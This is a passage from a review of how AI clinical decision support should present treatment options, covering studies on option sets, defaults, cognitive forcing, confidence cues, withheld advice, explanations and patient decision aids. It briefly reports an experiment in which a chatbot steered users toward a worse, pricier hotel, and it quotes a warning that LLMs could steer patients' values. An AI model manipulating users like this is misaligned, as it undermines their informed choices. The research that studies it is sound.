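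A system may list two treatments together because they are known to be about equally good, or because there is too little data on one of them to rule it out. These lists can look the same on the screen. In the first case, a patient can reasonably choose by side effects alone. In the second, the patient also needs to know that the less-studied treatment may be much worse. The display should therefore give the range of estimates for each treatment or explain why it is listed.

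The choice of statistical model also affects how informative the sets are. In one simulation with four treatments, two were equally good for about half the patients. The method found exactly that pair for 81% of these patients with one model, but for only 31% with another, which produced larger sets. Larger sets are more likely to include the best treatment, but they help the clinician less.

Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues also tested their methods on real records. For 18,538 cycles of hormone treatment for in-vitro fertilisation, they used a second method with an adjustable setting for how readily it drops options. As they set it to drop doses more readily, the highest of the six tended to go first and the middle ones stayed. Most patients still had several doses on their list, so a doctor could choose the lowest to reduce the risk of overstimulating the ovaries. In a trauma application,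 the only choice was whether to give a massive transfusion, and the method they judged best left that decision open for 15% of test patients.

A set of treatments is harder to evaluate than a single recommendation because the outcome depends on which treatment the doctor picks from it. If doctors chose at random from A, B and D in the table, average survival would be 79%. If they chose as they had in the past, say A 60% of the time, B 35% and D 5%, it would be about 83%. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues use both assumptions, but doctors might choose differently once they saw the list. Both calculations also measure only the average outcome, so a patient's informed choice of B over A counts as a loss.

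There is good evidence from outside medicine that people can choose well from a set of options. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) had 1,600 people play a wildfire-fighting game. In one version, an AI scored the possible moves and let players choose only from those close to the best. These players did about 30% better than people playing alone and over 2% better than the AI. Most of the gain came from the AI, which was much better than unaided players, but the players must have contributed something to beat it.

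The game had a single score, and players could not choose a move outside the set. Doctors need to be able to choose outside it, since a patient may have an allergy missing from the record or want a treatment the software has dropped. Some of the benefit might disappear if doctors have that freedom.

### Order, labels and defaults

Even when a system ranks several treatments, the top one can attract most of the attention. In the antidepressant experiment by Jacobs and colleagues, a poor drug at the top of the list lowered clinicians' scores even though better ones were listed just below it. The top drug was also labelled as the recommendation, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of position and label.

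The grouping of treatments also affects which ones doctors choose. Tannenbaum and colleagues varied how a prescribing screen presented the same options to primary care physicians. *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, by Altinger, Maher and colleagues, reports that the physicians chose aggressive treatments 11 percentage points less often when these shared a single line and the preferred treatments each had their own. A developer could therefore steer doctors without hiding any options. For example, a screen that listed three surgical techniques separately and put surveillance on one line at the bottom would probably lead more doctors to choose surgery.

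A default is the option that takes effect unless someone changes it. If the software had already filled in a referral for surgery, the urologist would have to change it to give his patient surveillance. A patient's current plan works in much the same way, and several experiments have tested whether adding alternatives makes doctors more likely to stick with it.

Developers can't avoid these effects completely, because every list has a layout. Shuffling the order for each patient would at least stop the same treatment from always benefiting. But it would not help a patient whose doctor picked the first item because it was first, and it would remove a ranking that is useful when some treatments are worse than others.

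### Whether more options make doctors keep the existing plan

The best-known evidence against long lists comes from Redelmeier and Shafir's *Medical decision making in situations that offer multiple alternatives* (1995). They sent a written case about a patient with osteoarthritis and chronic hip pain to members of a college of family physicians in Ontario, and 287 replied. The physicians had to decide whether to start a new medication. When one drug was available, 72% prescribed it, but when there were two similar drugs, only 53% prescribed either.

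This is odd, because a physician who would have prescribed the first drug has no reason to prescribe nothing when a second is available. Redelmeier and Shafir concluded that some physicians found it hard to choose between the drugs and so started neither. Neurologists and neurosurgeons showed a similar pattern when prioritising patients for carotid artery surgery. So did politicians deciding whether to close a hospital, though only 41 replied.

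The study has been influential. Collins (2025), in *More options, more action*, counted 622 citations of it by November 2025. However, Stanford University News Service's *Common psychological pitfall can skew complex medical decisions* quotes the researchers as calling such effects "often mild" and noting that doctors can usually consult colleagues, patients and the medical literature before they choose.

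Later studies of nearly the same hip case did not find the effect. Roswarski and Murray (2006), in *Supervision of Students May Protect Academic Physicians from Cognitive Bias*, surveyed 192 physicians in Indiana and found almost no difference between the one-drug and two-drug versions. Altinger and colleagues found a difference in the opposite direction.

| Study | Prescribed with one drug on offer | Prescribed with two |
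|---|---|---|
| Redelmeier and Shafir | 72% | 53% |
| Roswarski and Murray | 54.5% | 56.0% |
| Altinger and colleagues, hip case | 57.5% | 67.8% |

Roswarski and Murray did find the original pattern among physicians who did not supervise medical students. Of these, 33% put off the decision when one drug was available and 63% when two were. The researchers suggest that teaching protects doctors from the bias. But supervising students was one of several characteristics they examined in a fairly small sample, so the finding needs confirmation.

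The trial by Altinger and colleagues was larger, with 402 US primary care physicians, and added a second case, in which a patient with chronic back pain had recently taken the opioid oxycodone for three days and asked for three more days of it. When the physician started to order it, an alert suggested an anti-inflammatory drug instead. One group saw one alternative in each case, while the other saw two in the hip case and two to four in the back pain case.

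Across both cases, physicians chose an alternative in 62.1% of decisions when they had at least two, and in 44.0% when they had one. After adjustment, the odds of choosing an alternative were 1.90 times as high with at least two (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 3.30). The increase was much larger in the back pain case, from 30.5% to 56.4%. Having more than two alternatives made no further difference in that case, where physicians chose an alternative in 55.2% of decisions with two, 58.8% with three and 55.2% with four.

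Careless clicking could produce part of this result. A physician who picked at random would choose an alternative half the time if the list had one and two-thirds of the time if it had two, an increase of 17 percentage points. That would be more than enough to explain the 10-point rise in the hip case, but it is too small to explain the rise of about 25 points when physicians in the back pain case had two alternatives instead of one. Altinger and colleagues also excluded people who answered too quickly or failed attention checks.

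They suggest that physicians may have mentally grouped the drugs into anti-inflammatories and everything else. Two or more anti-inflammatories on the list could then look like an implicit recommendation for that kind of drug. If so, the longer list worked partly by steering physicians, which is a different benefit from widening their choice.

The trial provides limited evidence about sets of options from AI systems. The alert in the back pain case did not come from an AI system, and the hip case had no alert. The alternatives were all anti-inflammatory drugs that the researchers selected for their similar risks and benefits. Choosing between two such drugs is far easier for a doctor than choosing between surgery and surveillance, and there is much less to discuss with the patient.

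The back pain case also shows how researchers can count a decision as an improvement without considering what the patient wanted. The patient had asked for oxycodone, and the researchers had written the case so that either decision was reasonable. When physicians saw more alternatives, more of them overrode the request. They may have had good medical reasons, since opioids carry serious risks. But the researchers didn't measure whether physicians would have discussed the change with the patient, and an alert that lists several drugs doesn't prompt them to.

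These studies give little reason to fear that a second option will stop doctors from acting. They don't show that a list of options leads to better choices, because none of the cases had a best answer.

### The 2026 sepsis study

Sivaraman and colleagues directly compared showing a set of options with showing a single recommendation, in decisions where experts had rated every possible treatment. They first evaluated the AI's advice on the records of 6,928 sepsis patients who were not in the model's training data. They estimated how patients would have fared under the AI's advice by giving more weight to records in which the doctors' decisions matched what the AI would have recommended. They then compared this estimate with the results of the doctors' own decisions. They scored survival as +15 and death as −15, with small adjustments for changes in the severity of illness.

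| Patients | AI's advantage over doctors | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.97 | 1.22 to 4.61 |
| Plausible treatments differed widely | −1.43 | −4.21 to 1.83 |
| Many kinds of abnormal test result | −2.98 | −6.24 to 1.38 |
| Many plausible treatments | −1.70 | −4.97 to 3.72 |
| High severity score | 2.37 | −1.28 to 5.37 |

The AI did better than the doctors overall, but not in most of the complex groups. Its advantage was significantly smaller for patients whose plausible treatments differed widely, and for those with many abnormal results, than for other patients. Two in five patients were in the group with widely differing treatments. Severity of illness made no clear difference, so the problem seems to be complexity.

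A list of options is most useful when several quite different treatments are plausible, but the scores that produce the list are least reliable in those cases.

The researchers then ran an experiment with 228 US critical care physicians in late 2025. They wrote six complex vignettes from real records, and each physician decided on four to six of them, choosing from 14 to 16 treatments for the next four hours. Each physician saw one of three displays:

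- **Recommended treatment:** the treatment with the lowest estimated risk of death.
- **Options to consider:** the two or three treatments with the lowest risk.
- **Options to avoid:** the one to three treatments with the highest risk.

Each physician received no AI advice for one randomly selected case. Five sepsis experts had rated every treatment from 1 (most likely to harm the patient) to 7 (most likely to help) without seeing the AI's output. The researchers counted a choice as optimal if it had the highest rating for that case, and up to four treatments could tie.

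| Display | Optimal choices | Expected if physicians had always followed it |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |
| No AI | 47.1% | does not apply |

After adjustment, the odds of an optimal choice were 2.08 times as high when the AI showed a recommended treatment as when it showed options to avoid (95% confidence interval 1.39 to 3.12). No other difference was statistically significant, including those between each display and no AI, and between the recommendation and the options to consider. The researchers' planned analysis, which used the full seven-point scale, also found only the first difference significant, and barely so (p = 0.049).

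An additional analysis that accounted for advice quality did favour the recommendation over everything else, including no AI, but it used a looser standard, counting any choice experts thought good enough. This is a reason to repeat the experiment rather than conclude that showing one recommendation is best.

The physicians who saw an AI recommendation made far better choices than the AI recommended. Much of this reflects their own skill, because they would have chosen well in nearly half the cases without AI. Surprisingly, poor advice did not make their choices worse, although it did in most experiments on automation bias.

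### How physicians adapted weak advice

To find out why, Sivaraman and colleagues placed the treatments on a grid, with fluids along one side and vasopressors along the other. They checked whether each physician chose a treatment the AI had named, one next to it on the grid, or one further away.

A recommendation raised the share of physicians who chose exactly the recommended treatment from 8.0% to 26.8%. The increase was about the same for good and poor advice, which suggests some overreliance. But physicians' use of neighbouring treatments did depend on the quality of the advice. The share choosing one fell from 48.7% to 21.3% when the advice was good and rose from 25.5% to 38.8% when it was poor, though the rise could be due to chance. In the cases with poor advice, neighbouring treatments were much more likely to be optimal than more distant ones.

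Physicians often corrected a weak recommendation by changing part of it, and they tended to accept the advice about fluids and adjust the vasopressor. In one case, the share of physicians who chose to give fluid first, and add a vasopressor only if the patient did not respond, rose by 24 percentage points. The AI could not have recommended this plan, because none of the twelve treatments it could choose from was conditional.

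Seven physicians wrote that the AI had made them think harder or reassess the patient, and five of them had seen the single recommendation. One physician said it felt as if someone were watching and judging the decision. A recommendation that conflicts with a doctor's own plan may prompt the doctor to look again.

This explanation is plausible but tentative. The researchers added the analysis of neighbouring treatments after collecting the data, and it rests on six cases. In those cases, the weak advice was often only one step from a good treatment. If the AI had recommended something dangerous, a small adjustment would not have been enough.

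Showing physicians a list of options to consider did not protect them from poor advice. The share choosing a named treatment rose from 15.6% to 38.5%, and the increase was again similar for good and poor advice. The increase was 23 percentage points with a list and 19 with a single recommendation, though the comparison is rough because the list named more treatments. At least in this setting, these results count against the FDA's assumption that doctors over-rely on one answer more than on several.

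Warnings influenced physicians too. When the AI wrongly told them to avoid a good treatment, the share choosing such a treatment fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. Twenty-three physicians in this group said they would rather see what to do than what not to do.

Several physicians who saw the options to consider disliked getting conflicting alternatives. One found it "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence". Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that the longer displays distracted physicians from the patient's case. This could be a serious drawback in intensive care, as the median decision in the experiment took less than two minutes. But physicians rated all three displays about equally usable.

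### Why expert ratings don't settle a preference-sensitive decision

A panel of experts is a reasonable judge in these sepsis cases, where the main aim is survival and there is little time. Even so, the panel had to discuss 28 of the 88 treatments because its members' ratings were far apart.

The method would give misleading scores in the prostate case. Suppose 100 informed men have the same test results, and 60 would choose surveillance and 40 surgery. If a panel rated surgery as optimal, a display that led doctors to operate on all 100 would score 100%, even though surgery was the wrong treatment for 60 of them. A display that helped every man get the treatment he wanted would score only 40%. Ratings from a better panel would not fix this, since no single rating can be right for both groups.

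The sepsis vignettes left little room for patients' views. One described a man with advanced pancreatic cancer who did not want resuscitation or a breathing tube but otherwise wanted aggressive treatment, so that he could go home to his family. Physicians could take this into account but could not ask him how he would feel about a longer hospital stay. Three physicians commented that they wanted to include goals other than survival. The experiment measured medical quality as judged by experts and did not test whether patients would have taken part in the decision.

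Adapting the advice would also work differently, because a urologist cannot scale down a prostate removal the way a physician can halve the recommended fluid. The urologist could propose surveillance now and surgery if the cancer grows. This is a sensible compromise, but whether it suits the patient depends on how he feels about living with an untreated cancer. If a doctor adjusts the software's plan without telling the patient and presents the result as a single recommendation, the patient has no more choice than before.

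The frustration that physicians reported also means something different here. A physician choosing between two sepsis treatments with similar scores has to decide quickly and gains little from knowing that they are close, whereas a urologist who sees similar scores for surgery and surveillance learns that the choice should depend on the patient's preferences.

### Showing one option first and more on request

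Sivaraman and colleagues propose a compromise called progressive disclosure, in which the software would show the most direct advice first and let the user open further options. The software could also flag complex cases, such as those with many plausible treatments or very different ones, and present its advice differently for them.

This idea is promising for emergencies because it keeps the simple display that did best in the experiment and lets a physician who doubts the recommendation quickly find alternatives. But the experiment did not test this design, so its benefits are still a guess. Physicians who agree with the first treatment may never open the rest, and those who do may already have settled on a plan.

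The proposal suits preference-sensitive decisions less well. A urologist who sees "surgery" with a button for more options will look for alternatives only if he already suspects there is a choice. The patient can't press the button and may not know it exists. Surgery would in effect be the default, and the studies of doctors' recommendations suggest many patients would go along with it.

The software would suit these decisions better if it first showed the reasonable treatments and the likely outcomes of each, and ranked them only if the urologist asked. It could choose the display by counting the treatments that fall within the margin, showing one recommendation for a patient with meningitis and a list for the man with prostate cancer.

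Software could show several options whenever their scores fall within a set margin, but this would work only if the margin covered the trade-offs that patients care about. Suppose a frail woman of 85 has a cancer for which chemotherapy gives a 60% chance of surviving the year and comfort care gives 45%. With a 5% margin, the software would show her doctor only chemotherapy, even though she might well choose comfort care. To prevent this, hospitals could have clinicians and patients list in advance the decisions that always need a full set of options, whatever the scores.

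## Other ways to keep clinicians judging for themselves

Besides having the software propose a list of options, designers can keep its advice and change its timing, its wording, how certain it looks or whether it appears at all. They can also replace the recommendation with evidence. The experiments on these designs mostly measured how accurate people's decisions were. None included patients, so any effect on participation has to be inferred from how each design works.

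### Asking for the clinician's view first

Before they had AI, doctors used cognitive forcing strategies such as checklists, diagnostic time-outs and prompts to rule out an alternative, with mixed results. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a checklist that improved medical students' diagnoses, and a study in which training students in forcing strategies did not reduce their errors.

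In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) built cognitive forcing into an AI interface. They showed 199 members of the public pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the questions. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw either.

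| Chose the right ingredient to replace | No AI | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right (calculated from the rows above) | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing more than tripled accuracy, though people with no AI still did much better. When the AI was right, forcing seems to have lowered accuracy by about 5 percentage points, a difference small enough to be chance. Overall accuracy hardly changed. If these figures are right, forcing improves accuracy only when the AI is right less than about 79% of the time. With a more accurate AI, people would lose more by rejecting good advice than they would gain by catching bad advice.

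Participants who did well when the system's advice was wrong tended to like and trust the system less. Forcing also helped people more if they enjoyed demanding mental work, so the hospital staff who most need it could benefit least.

Professionals also resist advice more once they have given an answer. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Those who had to record their own findings before seeing the AI's findings agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their first answers. The extra step did not lengthen the task. But the AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so they were rejecting good advice. Those who answered first were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI, which suggests that committing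 to an answer made them more stubborn as well as more independent.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested a customised version of GPT-4 that gave its opinion either before or after physicians gave theirs. It could then compare the two opinions and comment on each. The 70 US physicians had an hour to work through up to six written diagnostic cases.

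The physicians scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, a difference that could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored significantly higher, by about 9 percentage points. Cases took an average of 631 seconds when the AI went first and 688 when it went second. This time difference was significant only after the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions, which increased it to about 90 seconds.

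This result is weaker evidence against asking physicians first than it appears, because the AI alone scored close to 90%, so anything that increased its influence was likely to raise scores. The researchers did not plant errors in the AI's advice, and the trial can't show which order protects better when the advice is bad. The 75% baseline without AI came from the first answers of the physicians who saw the AI second, so some of their improvement to 82% may have come from looking at the case again. After they saw the AI's opinion, their scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

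The order also affected the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had already received them, despite instructions to disregard them, and 3% of the time when it had not. A urologist who tells a chatbot that he is leaning towards surgery, then asks for its view, may therefore mistake a repetition of his own view for an independent opinion. Software could avoid this by generating the AI's answer before giving it the doctor's, and displaying the AI's answer only after the doctor has answered.

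Requiring more effort from people does not always protect them better. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports an experiment in which 150 people made everyday choices with a chatbot that tried to steer them, for instance towards a hotel with a worse rating and a higher price. They followed the chatbot 72% of the time with no warning and 54% with a warning they could dismiss. When they also had to write a reply to the warning, the figure was 63%, not significantly different from either. *Who Does What?* also cites research in which forcing made automation bias worse.

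Asking clinicians for their view before they see the ranking mainly protects accuracy. A urologist could enter "surveillance" without having asked the man with prostate cancer anything. If he enters it before the consultation, he may become less willing to change his mind when the patient disagrees, just as the radiologists seldom changed theirs. The step would do more for patient participation if it came after he had talked with the patient.

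### Signals of how far to trust the advice

A confidence signal shows clinicians when to check the advice more carefully, so they need not be equally suspicious in every case. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested such signals on 72 physicians with training in AI. The trial resembled the group's first, but it used ChatGPT-5.1 and gave every physician advice with serious errors in three of the six cases.

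The treatment group also received two cues. One showed ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, to set expectations. The other showed a numerical accuracy rating for the advice on each case, with a green, yellow or red traffic light. This rating was the average of ratings by three LLMs from different families.

The physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the cues made no difference in the three cases with good advice, the gain in the three with bad advice would be about 15 points. But the same average could also result from a larger gain on bad advice and a loss on good advice that received a poor rating. The trial tested both cues together, so it does not show which one worked. The researchers posted the study as a preprint in June 2026, so its results are provisional until peer review.

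The case-specific cue depends on other LLMs detecting the error. They may detect errors that researchers plant more easily than errors that LLMs make, because several models may share the same gap in knowledge. They would then rate the wrong advice highly, and the light would encourage the doctor to follow it. Averaging can also hide a useful disagreement. Ratings of 95, 90 and 25 average 70, the same as three ratings of 70, but the 25 may mean that one model detected something dangerous.

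The wording of a general accuracy figure may also matter. Vicente and Matute's *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports experiments, set in a medical context, that presented the same error rate either as the AI's accuracy or as its risk of error. Emphasising the risk of error did more to limit the AI's influence. Developers have an obvious reason to prefer "right in 90% of cases" to the equivalent "wrong in 10%".

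These signals could protect a patient from a dangerous drug, but they do little to help with a preference-sensitive decision. Three LLMs might all correctly rate surgery as medically reasonable for the man with prostate cancer, but a green light next to "surgery" could still make the urologist less likely to ask whether the man wants it.

### Withholding uncertain advice

In selective prediction, the software withholds advice that is likely to be wrong. Developers have often evaluated this approach with simulations that assume clinicians who receive no advice will decide as they would without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, a vignette study with 259 US clinicians.

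The patients were in hospital with acute respiratory failure. Each could have none, one or more of three conditions: pneumonia (treated with antibiotics), heart failure (diuretics) and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (steroids). Every clinician treated three patients without AI, then six with it. One group saw the AI's estimates for all three conditions. The other group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong estimates and a few of the right ones. The table covers only decisions on conditions whose estimates the system would withhold.

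| Treatment decisions | No AI | Estimates shown | Estimates withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treatment given when not needed (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Treatment omitted when needed (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the estimates removed nearly all the unnecessary treatment that wrong advice had caused. But clinicians still omitted treatment as often as when they saw the wrong estimates, and significantly more often than without AI. Jabbour and colleagues note that omitting treatment may be the more harmful error in respiratory failure.

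When the system gave no estimate for a condition, clinicians seem to have taken this as a sign that the patient did not have it. The students in Lyell and colleagues' prescribing experiment made a similar mistake when no alert appeared, but they had reason to think that the system had checked the prescription and found no problem. The clinicians had to confirm beforehand that a deferral did not count for or against a condition. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that the clinicians may still have misunderstood the deferrals, or that the conditions with visible estimates came to mind more easily and so seemed more likely.

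A deferral can also be evidence about whether a patient is ill. Suppose that 40 of 100 patients have pneumonia. The software marks pneumonia as likely in 30 of them and defers on the other 10. Of the 60 patients without pneumonia, it marks the disease as unlikely in 20 and defers on 40. Only 10 of the 50 deferred patients have pneumonia, or 20%, compared with 40% overall. A doctor using this system would be right to lower her estimate when it defers, but with another system the deferred patients might be the most likely to be ill. She could tell which kind of system she had if the screen showed how many earlier deferred patients turned out to have the disease.

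Experience with decision support tools might help. In an exploratory analysis, false negatives rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice, but by only 2 among those who had. The experienced group contained more physicians and older clinicians, which could explain the difference. The experiment also tested an unusually good form of selective prediction, because the researchers already knew which estimates were wrong, whereas real software has to predict this.

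When the right treatment depends on the patient's preferences, the reason the software gives for withholding its ranking matters most. Software could withhold its ranking of prostate treatments and explain that the choice depends on what the patient wants, which would prompt the urologist to ask him. The message "The model defers to you" leaves the decision to the doctor and does not mention the patient. Withholding only some of the information would be risky. If the screen showed outcome figures for surgery and surveillance but withheld them for radiotherapy, the urologist might treat radiotherapy as ruled out, and the patient might never hear about it.

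### Recommending or describing

Changing a few words of advice can reduce its influence without hiding it. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) asked 438 clinicians and 516 other people to choose between sending medical help and calling the police for eight calls about men in a mental health crisis. The researchers told them to call the police only if the man might become violent. The AI's advice was either prescriptive ("you should call for police help") or descriptive (a flag for risk of violence). Some participants received advice from a model that the researchers had trained to suggest the police more often for African-American and Muslim men.

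Without AI, the clinicians showed no significant bias. With biased prescriptive advice, their odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the call did not mention. With biased flags, neither difference was significant.

The next table shows how much a suggestion to call the police raised the clinicians' odds of doing so.

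| Model | Prescriptive advice | Descriptive flag |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 2.74 | 1.57 |
| Biased | 2.82 | 0.87 (not significant) |

If clinicians would call the police in 30% of cases when the AI did not suggest it, an unbiased recommendation would raise that to about 54% and an unbiased flag to about 40%. Good advice has less influence when it is given as a flag. Whether this is a loss depends on how often the clinicians would have been right anyway, which the experiment did not measure.

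Nobody knows why the clinicians followed the unbiased flags but not the biased ones. Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased model flagged so many calls that clinicians found it unreasonable. Clinicians might not notice a subtler bias. Even so, the result compares well with that of cognitive forcing in similar decisions. According to *AI Watchdog*, an experiment by Vejandla and colleagues (2026) on mental health emergencies found that cognitive forcing did not reduce the effect of biased AI.

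Descriptive wording could also help the patient take part, since he and his doctor have to weigh the outcomes themselves when they see figures without a recommendation. *Owning Decisions* argues that description leaves value judgements to people but is not itself free of values. For example, a screen that flagged only "higher risk of death under surveillance" would be descriptive but would still push the urologist towards surgery. A description that is useful to the patient has to cover the outcomes that might lead him to choose differently.

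### Explanations

Experiments give little support for developers' hope that clinicians would notice faulty reasoning if software explained its advice. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a 2023 vignette experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, explanations did not protect clinicians from a systematically biased model. In the antidepressant experiment by Jacobs and colleagues, clinicians scored lowest when an explanation accompanied bad advice. Buçinca and colleagues gave an explanation with every suggestion, but when the AI was wrong, participants who saw both from the start chose the right ingredient only 8% of the time.

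Checking an explanation takes effort, and people may treat its presence as a sign that the system is competent. Fluent text could make this worse. *Who Does What?* cites a study by Steyvers and colleagues in which explanations led people to overestimate how accurate an LLM's answers were.

An explanation can still expose an error if it includes something the doctor can easily check, such as a claim about kidney function that the chart contradicts. But an explanation such as "surgery, because he is fit and the tumour is small" may do harm even if it is accurate, because it gives the urologist a ready-made argument for surgery and nothing to tell the patient about surveillance.

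### Evidence for and against each option

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) makes a similar objection to cognitive forcing. Withholding a recommendation encourages people to think about alternatives, but the information they then receive explains only the machine's choice and does not help them assess the other options. Miller proposes evaluative AI, in which the user picks an option to examine and the software supplies evidence for and against it, without recommending an option.

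In the prostate example, if the urologist selected surveillance, the software would show the scan and biopsy results that suggest a slow-growing cancer, any that suggest otherwise, and how often men in the patient's position later need treatment. He could then do the same for surgery and radiotherapy. He would have to compare the options himself instead of deciding whether to accept a recommendation, and he could do so with the patient beside him.

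This design suits patient participation better than the others because the patient can suggest what to examine. If the man asks about doing nothing for now, the urologist can look up that option without having to argue against a software recommendation. The patient's influence still depends on whether the urologist enters the question and whether the evidence covers side effects as well as survival.

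Clinical evidence is limited. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) applies Miller's idea to a long-running case study of a diagnostic tool. A graph marks each five-second segment of a recording where the AI predicts a high risk, and clinicians can replay those segments and compare the prediction with their own assessment. The study describes how clinicians used the graph, but it was not a trial and did not concern treatment. The lung cancer system that Wang and colleagues tested is closer to treatment decisions because it explained when each option would be suitable. But it proposed the treatments itself, and no patients took part in the test.

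Evaluative AI would probably take more time than a single recommendation, and a busy doctor might examine only the treatment he already favours. Showing evidence for every reasonable option by default would reduce that risk but make the display longer. Some doctors may also benefit more than others. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* cites research in which people who enjoy effortful thinking gained more than others from explanations without a recommendation. In an emergency such as sepsis, a direct recommendation may be more practical. The man with prostate cancer usually has weeks to decide, so his urologist has time to discuss the evidence for each treatment with him.

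## Building the patient's preferences into the system

Even a urologist who knows the evidence for each treatment well has to find out what the patient wants. Most of the software described so far has no place to record the patient's preferences. A preference-aware tool collects and uses them. Dullabh and colleagues (2026) call this patient-centred clinical decision support, and count preferences among the data that come directly from patients.

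### The steps of a preference-aware tool

For the man of 66 with prostate cancer, such a tool could work in four steps:

1. It shows surgery, radiotherapy and surveillance, with the likely outcomes of each.
2. It asks what matters most to him, such as living longer, avoiding leakage or keeping his sex life.
3. It calculates which treatment best fits his answers, or displays them next to the outcomes so that he and the urologist can discuss the fit.
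4. It records the treatment they chose and why.

The outcomes come first so that the patient's preference is informed. In step 3, a calculation is simple if the software already scores treatments, because his own value weight can replace the developer's. A discussion takes longer but can cover things the formula leaves out. In step 4, a note such as "chose surveillance to protect his sex life, would reconsider if the cancer grows" is more useful than a weight of 0.9 to the next doctor, who can check whether the reason still applies.

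### Ways of asking, and how each distorts the answer

Rating is the quickest method. The patient marks the importance of each outcome from 1 to 10. He can easily rate everything as important, because giving one outcome a high rating doesn't require him to give another a lower one.

Turning ratings into weights can also bias the ranking. Suppose the software divides the patient's rating for survival by the sum of his ratings for survival and function. The most extreme answer in favour of survival, 10 against 1, gives a weight (w) of 10/11, or about 0.91. In the worked example, surgery ranked first only if w was above 0.9375. No answer he could give would rank surgery first, and the designer of the scale might not notice.

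Trade-off questions ask the patient what he would give up. In the worked example, surgery left 30 fewer men in 100 with their function intact. The software could ask how many extra survivors in 100 would just make up for that. If his answer is k, then w × k = (1 − w) × 30, so

w = 30 / (30 + k)

| Extra survivors he would need (k) | Weight on survival (w) | First in the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.968 | Surgery |
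| 2 | 0.9375 | Tie |
| 3 | 0.909 | Monitoring |
| 10 | 0.75 | Monitoring |

This method can produce the high weights that the rating scale missed, but the question is hard to answer. Few people have practice comparing small chances of death with larger chances of leakage, and a man may answer differently if the question mentions deaths instead of survivors. Some may refuse to put a number on a life.

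Conversation can bring out reasons and conditions that numbers miss, such as Alice's wish to live until her granddaughter is born. But the answers depend on who asks and how. A urologist who favours surgery may ask more about the fear of cancer than about sex. An LLM could hold the conversation instead, but it might also influence the answers. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) quotes a warning from Allen, Levy and Wilkinson that LLMs could end up "subtly steering patients toward certain value hierarchies".

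### Evidence from patient decision aids

Patient decision aids already carry out the first two steps, mostly without AI. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical research, describes them as pamphlets, videos or web-based resources. Its review *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024) pooled randomised trials comparing aids with usual care, covering 209 studies, 107,698 participants and 71 decisions.

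| Outcome | Effect of decision aids (95% confidence interval) | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, out of 100 | 11.9 points higher (10.6 to 13.2) | High |
| Accurate view of the risks | 1.94 times as likely (1.61 to 2.34) | High |
| Choice matches informed values | 1.75 times as likely (1.44 to 2.13) | Moderate |
| Patient passive, clinician decides | 0.72 times as likely (0.59 to 0.88) | High |

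If 40 of 100 patients made a choice that matched their informed values under usual care, about 70 would do so with a decision aid. If 25 of 100 left the decision to the clinician under usual care, about 18 would with an aid. The starting figures of 40 and 25 are invented. The review's evidence on participation is much stronger than that from any study of AI advice. Patients regretted their decisions about as much with an aid as without one. According to the magazine NZ Doctor, no study measured health outcomes linked to patients' preferences, so the review can't show whether patients got the results they cared about.

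A decision aid may add little where patients already get good support. *Effectiveness of a patient decision aid for women considering post-mastectomy breast reconstruction* reports a randomised trial in which the aid showed no clear advantage over good standard care, and women felt about equally well informed with and without it. Two earlier trials that it cites also compared aids with improved standard care and found no significant difference in decisional conflict, a measure of how unsure, uninformed or unsupported patients feel about a choice.

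*Evaluation of a Decision Aid in Kidney Care Counseling for Older Adults* had a similar result. Decisional conflict fell by 46 points on a 100-point scale among patients who received only counselling, and the aid brought no further reduction. Only 23 patients had the aid, but the large fall without it is a reason to be cautious about studies that lack a comparison group. *An online decision aid for patients with prostate cancer*, for example, reports that men in routine German care had less decisional conflict and knew more after using an aid, but some of them might have improved anyway as they learned about their disease.

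That article also cites a randomised trial in men recently diagnosed with prostate cancer, which is better evidence for the man in the example. Average decisional conflict fell from 53 to 31 among men given an aid and stayed around 50 among those given the usual information.

### An AI-enabled aid for knee arthritis

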